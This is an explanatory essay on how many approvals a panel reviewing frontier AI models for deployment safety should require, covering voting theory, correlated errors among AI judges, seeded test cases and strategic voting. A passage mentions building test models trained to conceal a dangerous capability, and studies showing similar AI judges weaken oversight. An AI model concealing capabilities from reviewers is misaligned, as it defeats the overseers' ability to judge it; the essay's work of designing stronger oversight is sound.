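Whether a second reviewer helps depends on how many approvals are required. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compared two ways of arranging a pair of decision-makers. In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead if either approves, and in a hierarchy it goes ahead only if both do. Two of the illustrative reviewers arranged as a polyarchy would pass 99% of safe models and 51% of unsafe ones, for a loss of 2.56. Arranged as a hierarchy, they would pass 81% of safe models and 9% of unsafe ones, for a loss of 0.64.

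The two arrangements differ only when the reviewers disagree, so the choice depends on whether a model with a split vote is worth releasing. Sah and Stiglitz show that unanimity is better when

$$p_{\text{safe}}(1 - p_{\text{safe}}) < \kappa\, p_{\text{unsafe}}(1 - p_{\text{unsafe}})$$

Here the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 5 × 0.21 = 1.05, so unanimity is clearly the better rule. One approval would be enough only if κ were below 0.43. A value that low might suit a competition for research ideas, but hardly a safety review.

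### The best quota for five reviewers

Five reviewers allow three more quotas between these extremes. The chance that an unsafe model gets at least four approvals is 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.031, and the other entries in the table are calculated the same way.

| Quota | Safe model passes | Unsafe model passes | Loss at κ = 5 | Best when κ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | over 0.999 | 0.832 | 4.16 | below 0.001 |
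| 2-of-5 | over 0.999 | 0.472 | 2.36 | 0.001 to 0.026 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.991 | 0.163 | 0.82 | 0.026 to 0.55 |
| 4-of-5 | 0.919 | 0.031 | 0.24 | 0.55 to 11.6 |
| 5-of-5 | 0.590 | 0.002 | 0.42 | 11.6 to 243 |

Four approvals is best. Majority rule passes about five times as many unsafe models, while unanimity refuses about five times as many safe ones.

The last column follows from the effect of raising the quota by one. Going from four to five changes the decision only for models with exactly four approvals. Safe models get exactly four 32.8% of the time and unsafe models 2.8% of the time, a ratio of 11.6, so refusing these models reduces the loss only if κ is above 11.6. For exactly three approvals the ratio is only 0.55, so requiring a fourth reduces the loss whenever κ exceeds 0.55. If κ is above 243, even five approvals are not strong enough evidence to justify deployment, and the panel does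 best to refuse every model.

This range is reassuringly wide. If the prior probability of danger is 0.2, four approvals remains the best quota whether a false release is 3 times or 46 times as bad as a false refusal. The prior needs more care, because if it were 0.4 and a false release were still 20 times as bad as a false refusal, κ would be 13.3 and the panel should require unanimity.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, derive several of these patterns for the general case. A quota above a simple majority is best when κ is greater than 1 and reviewers are more likely to approve a bad project than to reject a good one. The illustrative panel meets both conditions. The quota should be higher when the mix of projects is worse. It should also rise as members are added to the committee, but by less than the number added. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *Are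 qualified majority rules special?*, relate the best qualified majority to the members' ability, the size of the group and the prior bias towards the status quo, which for a safety panel is refusal.

In the illustrative example, expanding the panel from five reviewers to nine reduces the loss from 0.24 to 0.07, with a best quota of seven approvals out of nine. For a very large panel, the best quota is about 64% of reviewers.

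Extra reviewers add expense and delay. Sah and Stiglitz count the cost of reviewing, and note that a hierarchy saves effort because later reviewers see only what earlier ones approved. A 4-of-5 panel could also save effort by asking reviewers one at a time and stopping at the second refusal or the fourth approval. It would make the same decisions with an average of 2.8 reviews for an unsafe model and 4.3 for a safe one. However, reviewing in sequence takes longer, and the panel would not have a full tally to give to a leadership that can override it.

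### Reviewers of unequal skill

A quota gives every approval the same weight, which makes sense only if the reviewers are about equally good. When they aren't, the designer can weight each vote by how strongly it points towards a safe or an unsafe model. If reviewers err independently, the best rule adds up the logarithms of their likelihood ratios and releases the model when

$$\sum_{i\ \text{approves}} \ln\frac{p_{\text{safe},i}}{p_{\text{unsafe},i}} \;-\; \sum_{i\ \text{refuses}} \ln\frac{1-p_{\text{unsafe},i}}{1-p_{\text{safe},i}} \;\geq\; \ln \kappa$$

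Each illustrative reviewer's approval adds ln 3 ≈ 1.10 to the total and each refusal subtracts ln 7 ≈ 1.95, against a threshold of ln 5 ≈ 1.61. Four approvals and one refusal total 2.45, which exceeds the threshold, but three approvals and two refusals total −0.60, which does not. With identical reviewers, the weighted rule is therefore equivalent to the 4-of-5 quota. A refusal counts for more than an approval because these reviewers rarely refuse a safe model but fairly often approve an unsafe one.

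Nitzan and Paroush studied groups whose members share the same aims but differ in ability in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, prove the best-known version of the optimal rule, for independent voters and two options that are equally likely to be right. It gives a voter who is right with probability $p$ a weight proportional to $\ln(p/(1-p))$. One voter with an accuracy of 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, more than four voters with an accuracy of 0.6 put together (1.62), so in a group of these five the most accurate voter should decide alone. That voter would be right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple majority of the five. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984) sets out how the best rule can be a simple majority, a qualified majority, a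 weighted vote or a single expert, depending on the members' abilities and the decision-maker's preferences.

Sometimes the weights give one reviewer a veto. If the other four all approve, their approvals multiply the prior odds that the model is safe by 3⁴ = 81. The fifth reviewer's refusal should still stop the release if it brings this multiplier below κ = 5, which happens when she is more than 81 / 5 = 16.2 times as likely to refuse an unsafe model as a safe one. An ordinary member of the panel is only 7 times as likely, but a specialist who refuses 90% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones is 18 times as likely. With her on the panel, the best rule requires her approval and that of at least three of the other four.

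A reviewer can qualify for a veto without high overall accuracy. For example, a very lenient reviewer who refuses 20% of unsafe models and 1% of safe ones qualifies because her refusals are strong evidence that a model is unsafe, even though her approvals give the panel almost no information.

In this example the specialist's veto barely improves the decision, giving a loss of 0.142 compared with 0.145 for a plain 4-of-5 quota with the same five people. The designer would also have to estimate the specialist's error rates accurately enough to know that she is above 16.2, and a developer who wanted to corrupt the panel would know to target her. A simple quota seems preferable unless the differences in skill are large and well measured.

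### When reviewers make the same mistakes

All of these figures assume that reviewers' errors are independent. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, drop that assumption and work out how correlated errors affect each quota.

In their model, each reviewer in effect forms a score for how dangerous the AI model looks and approves if the score falls below a cutoff. Part of the score is common to everyone and part is the reviewer's own:

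$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\, W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\, \varepsilon_i$$

The common factor $W$ and the individual parts $\varepsilon_i$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. $W$ could represent a test suite that every reviewer uses. If the suite misses a danger, every reviewer's score drops and they are all more likely to approve. In this model, the error correlation ρ is the correlation between two reviewers' scores.

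For a given value of $W$, the votes are independent again, and each reviewer approves with probability

$$q(W) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p) - \sqrt{\rho}\, W}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The chance of release is the earlier formula for $A$ with $q(W)$ in place of $p$, averaged over all values of $W$. Every reviewer still approves 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones. Only the tendency to err together changes.

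For the illustrative panel, with the same ρ on safe and unsafe models, the formula gives these results.

| ρ | 4-of-5: safe passes | 4-of-5: unsafe passes | 4-of-5: loss | 5-of-5: safe passes | 5-of-5: unsafe passes | 5-of-5: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 3.1% | 0.24 | 59% | 0.2% | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 89% | 7.3% | 0.47 | 64% | 1.4% | 0.44 |
| 0.6 | 87% | 16% | 0.94 | 73% | 7.6% | 0.65 |

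At ρ = 0.6, the 4-of-5 quota passes five times as many unsafe models as it would with independent reviewers, and it is barely better than refusing every model. Unanimity is already slightly better than the 4-of-5 quota at ρ = 0.2. Exactly four approvals are 11.6 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one when reviewers are independent, but only 1.6 times as likely at ρ = 0.6. For five approvals, the ratio falls from 243 to 9.7, so at ρ = 0.6 no quota for this panel would be worth using if κ were above 9.7.

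Hiring more reviewers doesn't solve the problem. As a panel grows, the individual parts of the scores average out but the common factor stays. Li and Hai show that under majority rule, the share of unsafe models that pass approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{unsafe}})}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

With ρ = 0.6 and reviewers who each pass 30% of unsafe models, this is Φ(−0.524 / 0.775) ≈ 0.25, so even an unlimited number of reviewers would still pass about 25% of unsafe models. A stricter quota does better, but if ρ is also 0.6 on safe models, the best quota for an unlimited panel is about 93% approval, and its loss is still 0.48, twice that of five independent reviewers.

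Lundberg (2017) cites a result that the jury theorem still holds when voters are correlated, if the average correlation between them shrinks to zero as the group grows. A panel that keeps finding reviewers with new methods might meet this condition, but one that adds more people to run the same tests does not.

### When unanimous approval is weak evidence

Reviewers may be more likely to make the same mistake on unsafe models than on safe ones. They could all miss a well-hidden danger, while false alarms might come from each reviewer's own quirks. Unanimous approval could then mean either that the model is safe or that it is unsafe in a way none of the reviewers can see.

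Suppose fifteen reviewers have the usual error rates, with ρ = 0 on safe models and 0.6 on unsafe ones. Fourteen approvals are 12.7 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, but fifteen are only 7.6 times as likely. When reviewers judge a safe model independently, one of them will quite often refuse it by mistake, so unanimous approval is slightly suspicious. Li and Hai give a similar example with nine reviewers, in which unanimous approval is weaker evidence of safety than eight approvals.

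If κ were 10, the lowest-loss rule for these fifteen reviewers would release a model with fourteen approvals but refuse one with fifteen. This rule would not be strategyproof, so it would be safer to keep an ordinary quota and require at least one test of a different kind for every model. In a panel of five with the same correlations, more approvals are always stronger evidence of safety, but a safe model is only about 8 times as likely as an unsafe one to be approved unanimously. If the reviewers were fully independent, it would be 243 times as likely.

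### How correlated AI reviewers are

Li and Hai also measured these correlations. They asked 28 language models to approve or reject 1,557 items with known answers, drawn from four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking solutions to mathematics problems, reviewing code and judging whether answers were true. Each model judged every item four times, once at its most deterministic setting and three times with some randomness, which produced 174,384 votes. Li and Hai estimated error rates and correlations from the odd-numbered items and used these estimates to choose quotas for committees of three to nine members. They then measured the losses on the even-numbered items.

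The average loss, multiplied by 100, was 60.25 under majority rule. Choosing the quota from error rates and the loss from each kind of mistake, while assuming independence, reduced it to 52.50. Allowing for correlation reduced it further to 50.77. Most of the gain came from weighing the two kinds of mistake properly, while modelling the correlation added only 1.73 (95% interval 0.68 to 2.33). The methods with and without correlation chose different quotas in about 41% of cases.

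A safety panel might gain more from modelling correlation than these averages suggest. Li and Hai used values of κ between 0.25 and 4, while the illustrative panel has a κ of 5. At ρ = 0.6, using the quota that assumes independence would raise that panel's loss from 0.65 to 0.94. But Li and Hai's tasks were short yes-or-no benchmark questions, whereas in a deployment review a team studies one model for weeks, so neither the correlations nor the gains carry over directly.

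The average correlation between open-weight models from different families was about 0.6 on both good and bad items, and the table above uses this figure. Repeated answers from the same model had a median correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three reduced the loss by only 0.001, so a developer gains almost nothing by polling one AI reviewer three times.

Other researchers express shared errors as an effective number of independent judges. If $r$ is the average correlation between judges' errors, then

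$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

This $r$ is the correlation between reviewers' right and wrong answers, so it is usually lower than Li and Hai's ρ, which is the correlation between their underlying scores. For the illustrative panel, ρ = 0.6 corresponds to $r$ ≈ 0.39 on unsafe models, which makes the five reviewers worth about two independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found almost the same average correlation, 0.391, among nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. The nine models were worth 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators, and some items were debatable. But by the same formula, human annotators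 were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges across three datasets, so the models did seem to share more of their errors than people did.

More capable judges can make more similar mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Ten judges built from five smaller open-weight models had an error correlation of only 0.21. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models improve.

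Using models from different companies may not make their judgements much more independent. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. Li and Hai could not distinguish same-family pairs of models from cross-family pairs after controlling for capability and task. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 among the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

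Adding reviewers who make independent errors is useful only if they are also reasonably accurate. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, adding five weaker, open-weight judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups tended to make different mistakes. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time on that benchmark, slightly less than the 93.3% that the three best judges achieved on their own.

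A panel can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. Better ways of counting votes may not help much. Kohli tried both weighting judges by accuracy and a standard method for inferring each judge's error rates, and recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost through correlation.

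None of these studies measured a panel that combines a developer's safety team, a government institute and outside evaluators. These reviewers' different incentives and access might make their errors less alike than those of language models. But they may all rely on the same published evaluations, and some now use language models for part of the work.

### Estimating error rates from known cases

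To measure a panel's actual error rates, a designer needs cases with known answers. Past decisions are an incomplete source, since nobody usually learns whether a refused model was safe. They can also be badly misleading. If the designer looks only at models that a 4-of-5 panel released and that later proved unsafe, a reviewer who approves 30% of unsafe models will appear to have approved 82% of them, because every model in that sample had at least four approvals.

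Seeded cases avoid this problem. The designer builds cases with known answers and mixes them with real ones without telling the reviewers which are which. For example, she might train a model to conceal a dangerous capability, or disable one of its safeguards. Li and Hai built their mathematics and code tasks in a similar way. For mathematics, they altered one calculation in a correct solution and carried the error through to the answer. For code, they changed one part of a working program and confirmed that it then failed an official test.

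The designer first counts how often each reviewer approves safe cases and unsafe ones, and how often each pair of reviewers approves the same unsafe case. If two reviewers each approve 30% of unsafe cases and their judgements are independent, both will approve about 9%. If both approve 17%, ρ is about 0.6. Repeating this for every pair, separately for safe and unsafe cases, gives the inputs to Li and Hai's model. The designer can then calculate the loss under every quota, choose the one with the lowest loss, and check the choice on cases left out of the estimates.

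Estimating how often reviewers approve unsafe models, individually and in pairs, takes many cases. With 30 unsafe cases, an observed approval rate of 30% has a 95% margin of about 16 percentage points on either side. If all five reviewers were at the top of that range, requiring unanimity would be better than requiring four approvals. With 200 cases, the margin is about 6 points, and requiring four approvals is best throughout the range, provided that errors are independent. The counts for pairs are noisier still. In 30 cases, we would expect roughly three joint approvals if errors were independent and five if ρ = 0.6, a difference that could easily be chance. In 200 cases, the expected counts are 18 and 35.

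Two hundred dangerous models would be expensive to build, and minor variations on one model don't count as separate cases, because a reviewer who misses the danger in one will probably miss it in the others. A designer with only a few dozen cases should treat the estimated correlation as a rough guide and check whether the chosen quota would still be reasonable at ρ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.6. Li and Hai had trouble estimating correlations even with far more data. They had to adjust about 77% of their estimated correlation tables mathematically before using them, and they could not estimate correlations at all for models that approved or rejected nearly everything.

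Labels do not have to be perfect. When Hossain and colleagues deliberately reversed between 1% and 10% of theirs, the estimated correlation moved only from 0.208 to 0.226. They also warn against relying on the average correlation alone. If a few judges share a weakness, the average can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable, so the designer should check which reviewers missed which dangers.

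More fundamentally, people can seed only the dangers they have thought of. Reviewers have probably thought of many of the same ones, but a danger that is new to everyone is the kind they would all miss. Estimates from seeded cases may therefore understate how correlated reviewers' errors are on the unsafe models that matter most.

### When κ is uncertain

Seeded cases can't be used to estimate κ, because the designer chooses what share of them is unsafe, and that share doesn't show how often real models are unsafe. Li and Hai suggest estimating this frequency from past cases whose true status is known, or from a separate model of how common unsafe cases are, and deciding separately how much worse a false release is than a false refusal. For frontier AI models, the frequency is hard to estimate and the comparison of the two errors is partly a value judgement, so it is more honest to give a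 range than a single number.

The designer often needs only a range for κ. If the designer believes that κ is between 2 and 8, four approvals is the best quota throughout. A range from 5 to 20 is harder because the best quota switches to unanimity at 11.6. At κ = 5, the loss is 0.19 higher under unanimity than under 4-of-5, while at κ = 20 it is 0.24 higher under 4-of-5. A designer who wants to minimize the largest possible regret would therefore choose unanimity, though only narrowly.

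If she can put probabilities on the cost ratio κ and is confident about the prior, she needs only the average value of κ, because the loss rises linearly with κ. An average of 8 would favour four approvals and an average of 15 would favour five. A small chance of catastrophe can therefore change the quota. If κ has a 90% chance of being 5 and a 10% chance of being 100, the average is 14.5 and the panel should require unanimity, even though four approvals would be better if κ is 5.

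## When reviewers vote with an eye to each other's votes

The losses for each quota rest on the assumption that reviewers vote sincerely. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that people who hold different evidence may have reason not to vote sincerely, even if they all prefer the better of two options.

Suppose the five reviewers share the designer's aim of minimising the expected loss at κ = 5, and differ only in what their tests found. Good evidence is three times as likely to come from a safe model as from an unsafe one, and bad evidence is seven times as likely to come from an unsafe one. A sincere reviewer approves on good evidence and refuses on bad. (Austen-Smith and Banks call this informative voting. They keep the word "sincere" for the vote a reviewer would cast if the decision were hers alone, which at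 κ = 5 would always be a refusal, because one set of good evidence isn't enough to justify release.)

### When a single vote decides the outcome

Under unanimity, a reviewer's vote matters only when the other four approve, so a reviewer with bad evidence can choose her vote as if they had. If the others vote sincerely, their approvals mean that all four have good evidence, which multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 3⁴ = 81. Her own bad evidence divides the odds by 7, which leaves a factor of 81 / 7 ≈ 11.6. This is well above κ = 5, so she should approve the model even though her own tests went badly.

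She doesn't need to guess how the others voted, and if she alone reasons this way, she lowers the expected loss for everybody. But the reasoning fails if every reviewer uses it, because they would all approve even on bad evidence and she would learn nothing from the other four approvals. She would have only her own bad evidence to go on, so she should refuse.

The panel is in equilibrium when no reviewer could lower the expected loss by changing only her own way of voting. If all five vote in the same way, this happens under unanimity when a reviewer with bad evidence approves with a probability σ that leaves her indifferent between her two votes:

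$$\left(\frac{0.9 + 0.1\sigma}{0.3 + 0.7\sigma}\right)^4 \times \frac{1}{7} = 5$$

The fraction is the probability that a reviewer approves a safe model divided by the probability that they approve an unsafe one, and it now includes approvals from reviewers with bad evidence. The solution is σ ≈ 0.11. An unsafe model then passes 0.74% of the time instead of 0.24%, and a safe one passes 63% of the time instead of 59%.

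False releases triple, yet the expected loss falls slightly, from 0.42 to 0.41, because the extra approvals release some safe models that would otherwise be blocked. The reviewers are in effect correcting for a quota that is too strict at κ = 5. They could reduce the loss further, to 0.38, by coordinating so that one of them always approved and the other four voted sincerely. The rule would then work like unanimity among four people. This is also an equilibrium, although a designer would probably object to a reviewer who approved everything.

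Majority rule pushes reviewers the other way. Under a 3-of-5 quota, a reviewer is pivotal when the other four split two against two. If the model passed her own tests, the factor is 3³ / 7² ≈ 0.55, so she should vote to refuse it anyway. The table shows the same calculation for three quotas, assuming that the other four vote sincerely.

| Quota | The other four when she is pivotal | Factor if her evidence is good | Factor if her evidence is bad | Her better vote at κ = 5 |
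|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 2 approve, 2 refuse | 0.55 | 0.03 | Refuse either way |
| 4-of-5 | 3 approve, 1 refuses | 11.6 | 0.55 | Follow her evidence |
| 5-of-5 | 4 approve | 243 | 11.6 | Approve either way |

Only the 4-of-5 quota makes sincere voting an equilibrium. In the symmetric equilibrium under 3-of-5, reviewers vote to refuse about 26% of the time when their evidence is good. This cuts false releases from 16% to 7.6% and the loss from 0.82 to 0.59. That loss is still far above the 0.24 from sincere voting under 4-of-5.

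### Why the best quota keeps votes sincere

The 4-of-5 quota also had the lowest loss, and this is no coincidence. McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation by Rational Agents*, gives a short general argument. When reviewers vote in the way that minimises the group's expected loss, none of them can do better by voting differently. They all have the same aim, so a change that lowered one reviewer's expected loss would also lower the group's, which is already as low as it can be. The best way of voting is therefore an equilibrium.

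At κ = 5, sincere voting under a 4-of-5 quota makes the best use of the five reviewers' evidence, so no reviewer can improve on it by voting differently. Sincere voting is an equilibrium under this quota for κ from 0.55 to 11.6, which is also the range for which the quota is best.

If the designer has chosen the quota well, reviewers who accept her value of κ will therefore vote sincerely without being asked. If the reviewers privately put κ at 15, one with good evidence would reason that even when her vote decides the outcome, the evidence favours safety by a factor of only 11.6. She and her colleagues would then refuse every model. It helps if the designer tells reviewers how much worse she considers a false release, and finds out whether they agree before appointing them.

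McLennan's result also does not rule out worse equilibria. If every reviewer votes to refuse every model, no single vote can change the outcome, so no reviewer gains by voting differently. A panel is unlikely to fall into this equilibrium by accident.

Correlated errors change which quota makes sincere voting an equilibrium. At an error correlation of ρ = 0.6, exactly four sets of good evidence out of five are only 1.6 times as likely to come from a safe model as from an unsafe one. This is below the ratio of 5 needed to approve, so a reviewer with bad evidence should refuse under unanimity. Sincere voting is therefore an equilibrium under unanimity, and unanimity is the better quota at that correlation. The pivotal argument against unanimity is strongest when reviewers' errors are independent, and the errors of language models from different developers are far from independent.

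### Large panels and the case against unanimity

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, drew a striking conclusion from this reasoning. In their model, guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and each of $n$ jurors privately receives a signal that is right with probability $p$, where $p$ is above one half. A juror prefers to convict if the probability of guilt is above $q$. Assume that $q > 1 - p$, so that a juror who had only a signal of innocence would acquit. In the symmetric equilibrium in which votes respond to signals, the chance that a unanimous jury convicts an innocent defendant approaches

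$$\left(\frac{(1-q)(1-p)}{q\,p}\right)^{p/(2p-1)}$$

as $n$ grows. The chance that it acquits a guilty one approaches

$$1 - \left(\frac{(1-q)(1-p)}{q\,p}\right)^{(1-p)/(2p-1)}$$

Both limits are above zero, so enlarging a jury that must be unanimous to convict never eliminates either mistake. If conviction instead requires any fixed fraction of the votes strictly between zero and one, the chances of both mistakes approach zero as the jury grows.

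The same calculation for the illustrative reviewers gives limits of 1.6% for false releases and 45% for false refusals. If they voted sincerely, a very large panel would refuse nearly every model, safe or unsafe. Strategic voting prevents that, but under unanimity it also makes false releases more common as the panel grows, from 0.74% with five reviewers to 1.1% with ten.

With ten reviewers, the best quota is seven approvals, and sincere voting is an equilibrium under it. A 7-of-10 panel also passes about 1.1% of unsafe models, so unanimity no longer protects better than the lower quota, and it passes only 59% of safe models, compared with 99% under 7-of-10. With five reviewers, unanimity still passes fewer unsafe models than 4-of-5 does (0.74% against 3.1%), so a designer who cares almost only about avoiding false releases could reasonably prefer it.

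These results depend on reviewers who never speak to each other before they vote. Real juries deliberate, and so would most safety panels.

### Talking before the vote

Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) replied to Feddersen and Pesendorfer by adding two features of real trials to their model. The first is communication through a straw poll, a non-binding vote that shows everyone how the evidence stands. The second is the mistrial, in which a new jury replaces one that can't agree to convict or acquit.

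A straw poll removes this difficulty for the five reviewers who share κ = 5. Each honestly reports whether her evidence is good or bad. If at least four report good evidence, all five approve, including any reviewer whose own evidence was bad, and otherwise all five refuse. Nobody gains by lying in the poll, because a lie could only make the shared decision worse. A unanimity rule then has the same false-release rate (3.1%) and loss (0.24) as the 4-of-5 quota without discussion.

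Mistrials help in a different way. A lone refusal leads to a mistrial instead of an acquittal, so a juror has less reason to give up her own view when the others all want to convict. For both features, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* identifies conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium, and shows that unanimity then does better than any other rule. For a safety panel, the equivalent of a mistrial would be to send a model with a split vote to new reviewers. This could be slow, since an unsafe model would need about six rounds on average if five sincere reviewers had to be unanimous either way.

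Straw polls work less well when reviewers weigh the two mistakes differently. Suppose E puts κ at 20 while the other four put it at 5, and the panel requires unanimity. After an honest poll, E approves only if all five sets of evidence are good, because four good and one bad give a factor of 11.6, below her 20. If A's tests went badly, her report matters only when the other four all have good evidence. In that case she wants the model released, since 11.6 is above her 5, but E will veto it if A tells the truth, so A claims that her tests went well.

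Lowering the quota to 4-of-5 removes A's reason to lie, since the other four reviewers can release the model without E, but it gives E a reason to lie. If E and exactly three others have good evidence, an honest report from E leads to a release she considers too risky, so she is better off saying her tests went badly.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2006), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules*, prove more generally that under unanimity, debate can bring out everyone's evidence only if all members know that they would always want the same decision given the same evidence. Whenever full sharing is possible under unanimity, it is possible under every other rule too. Majority rule, unlike unanimity, can sometimes sustain full sharing among members who are unsure of each other's preferences. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity seems to promote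 discussion less well than some had believed. Many people expect it to make a group talk more because everyone has to be persuaded.

Gerardi and Yariv (2007), in *Deliberative Voting*, found that once members can talk freely, every rule except the two unanimity rules, one for each verdict, allows the same set of equilibrium outcomes. For five reviewers, 2-of-5, 3-of-5 and 4-of-5 are therefore equivalent, while 1-of-5 and 5-of-5 differ from them. If the reviewers agree on a decision in discussion and all vote for it, one person who votes differently can't change the result under any quota from two to four, and so gains nothing by it, whereas under unanimity one person can change the result.

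A designer still has to worry about the quota, because the theorem concerns which outcomes are possible, and some of those are bad. It also relies on reviewers being willing to vote for a decision they dislike because their own vote won't change the result. A safety reviewer who thinks a model is dangerous may well vote against it even when she knows she will lose, and if enough colleagues do the same, the quota again affects the decision.

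### What people do in experiments

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested whether people actually reason about being pivotal. Groups of three or six had to work out which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. Each person privately saw one ball, whose colour indicated the right jar 70% of the time. The groups decided by majority or by unanimity, some after a straw poll.

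Under unanimity without a straw poll, the theory predicts that people whose ball points to "innocence" will still vote to "convict" 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% in groups of six. The observed rates were about 36% and 48%. People did vote against their own evidence, and more often in the larger groups, but the increase was smaller than predicted.

The groups' decisions fitted the theory less well. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's argument implies that unanimity can produce more wrongful convictions than majority rule, but in the experiment it produced fewer. Guarnaschelli and colleagues explain this with a model in which people sometimes choose the worse vote by mistake, and do so more often when the mistake barely lowers their expected payoff. Under unanimity, one mistaken vote to acquit in a group of six prevents a conviction. When there was a straw poll, most people reported their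 ball honestly.

Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, let people discuss the problem in their own words. Groups of nine decided by simple majority, a two-thirds majority or unanimity, and their members had either common or conflicting interests. Without discussion, the three rules produced clearly different outcomes, in the directions theory predicts. Free discussion greatly reduced those differences and improved decisions under every rule. People mostly messaged the whole group and revealed what they had seen, even in groups with conflicting interests, where some members had, in theory, a reason to mislead the rest.

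This is encouraging for safety panels, but a coloured ball is about the easiest evidence to share, because one word describes it and everybody knows exactly how reliable it is. A reviewer who has spent a month attacking a model has findings that are much harder to convey, and she may not know herself how reliable they are.

### Voting in turn or all at once

If reviewers vote aloud one after another, later reviewers know how earlier ones voted. Under the 4-of-5 quota, this should not change the vote of a reviewer who reasons about being pivotal. Suppose she votes last, has bad evidence, and sees three approvals and one refusal. She would have assumed this same split in a simultaneous vote, so she refuses, as she would have then. If she sees any other split, her vote doesn't affect the outcome.

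Many people probably don't vote this way. A reviewer may only want her own vote to be correct, in which case earlier votes are always useful to her. Suppose each reviewer votes for whichever state looks more likely, given the prior odds of 4 to 1 that the model is safe, her own evidence and the votes so far. If the first reviewer approves, the odds rise to 12 to 1. Even if the second reviewer has bad evidence, the odds only fall to 12 / 7, or about 1.7 to 1, in favour of safety, so she approves whatever her tests found. The third learns nothing from that second approval and is in the same position, as are the fourth and fifth.

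The panel has now approved the model unanimously based on one reviewer's tests. If all five had voted sincerely and simultaneously, unanimous approval would have been 243 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, but here it is only about 3 times as likely. Under a 4-of-5 quota, an unsafe model would pass 32% of the time when reviewers vote in turn like this, compared with 3.1% when they vote sincerely and simultaneously.

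The FDA's advisory committees can help show how far real experts behave this way. Until 2007, members announced and explained their votes aloud, one by one, in seating order. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx), the member asked to vote first replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." In August 2007, the FDA changed the procedure to stop earlier voters from influencing later ones. Members now vote at the same time, usually by electronic button, and explain their votes only afterwards.

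Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, analysed 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014. Under sequential voting, 48% of the questions ended in a unanimous vote, compared with 29% under simultaneous voting. Members may have been following each other, but the questions might also have been easier in the earlier years, so Newham and Midjord built a statistical model with two kinds of member: one who relies only on her own evidence, and one who also considers the earlier votes. The exact order of the votes helps to separate the two kinds, and the simultaneous votes show how members behave when they have nobody to follow.

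They estimate that about half the members took earlier votes into account, but that only about 9% of sequential votes were herd votes, meaning the member would have voted the other way if she had ignored the others. A member's own evidence usually agrees with the earlier votes, so her willingness to follow them usually doesn't change her vote. Temporary members were more prone to herding than regular ones (55% against 38%). In the model, committees reach the right assessment more often when members vote simultaneously. The advantage is largest when members have poor evidence or forget that earlier voters may also have been following others.

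Nine percent is much milder than the cascade in the illustrative panel, but the herding in Newham and Midjord's simulations still raised the share of unanimous votes from 9% to 25% when the question was evenly balanced beforehand. This matters because decision-makers treat unanimity as strong evidence. According to *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, the FDA follows its committees' unanimous recommendations 97% of the time and majority ones 82%.

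That study also offers a different explanation for the fall in unanimity. It covers 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016 and measures how widely each discussion ranged by the variety of meanings in the words spoken. After the switch, discussions ranged more widely, speaking time was more even, and the share of questions that named another committee member rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. The proposed reason is that members could no longer see the others' votes before casting their own, so they had to find out what the others knew before the vote. Adjusted for other differences between the meetings, the chance of a unanimous vote fell from 45% to 32%, and the broader discussions accounted for just over half of this drop.

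The rest of the drop was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but it was not much smaller than the part due to discussion, so herding could still have had a substantial effect. Discussion and herding could both have contributed, and either would be a reason to have reviewers vote simultaneously.

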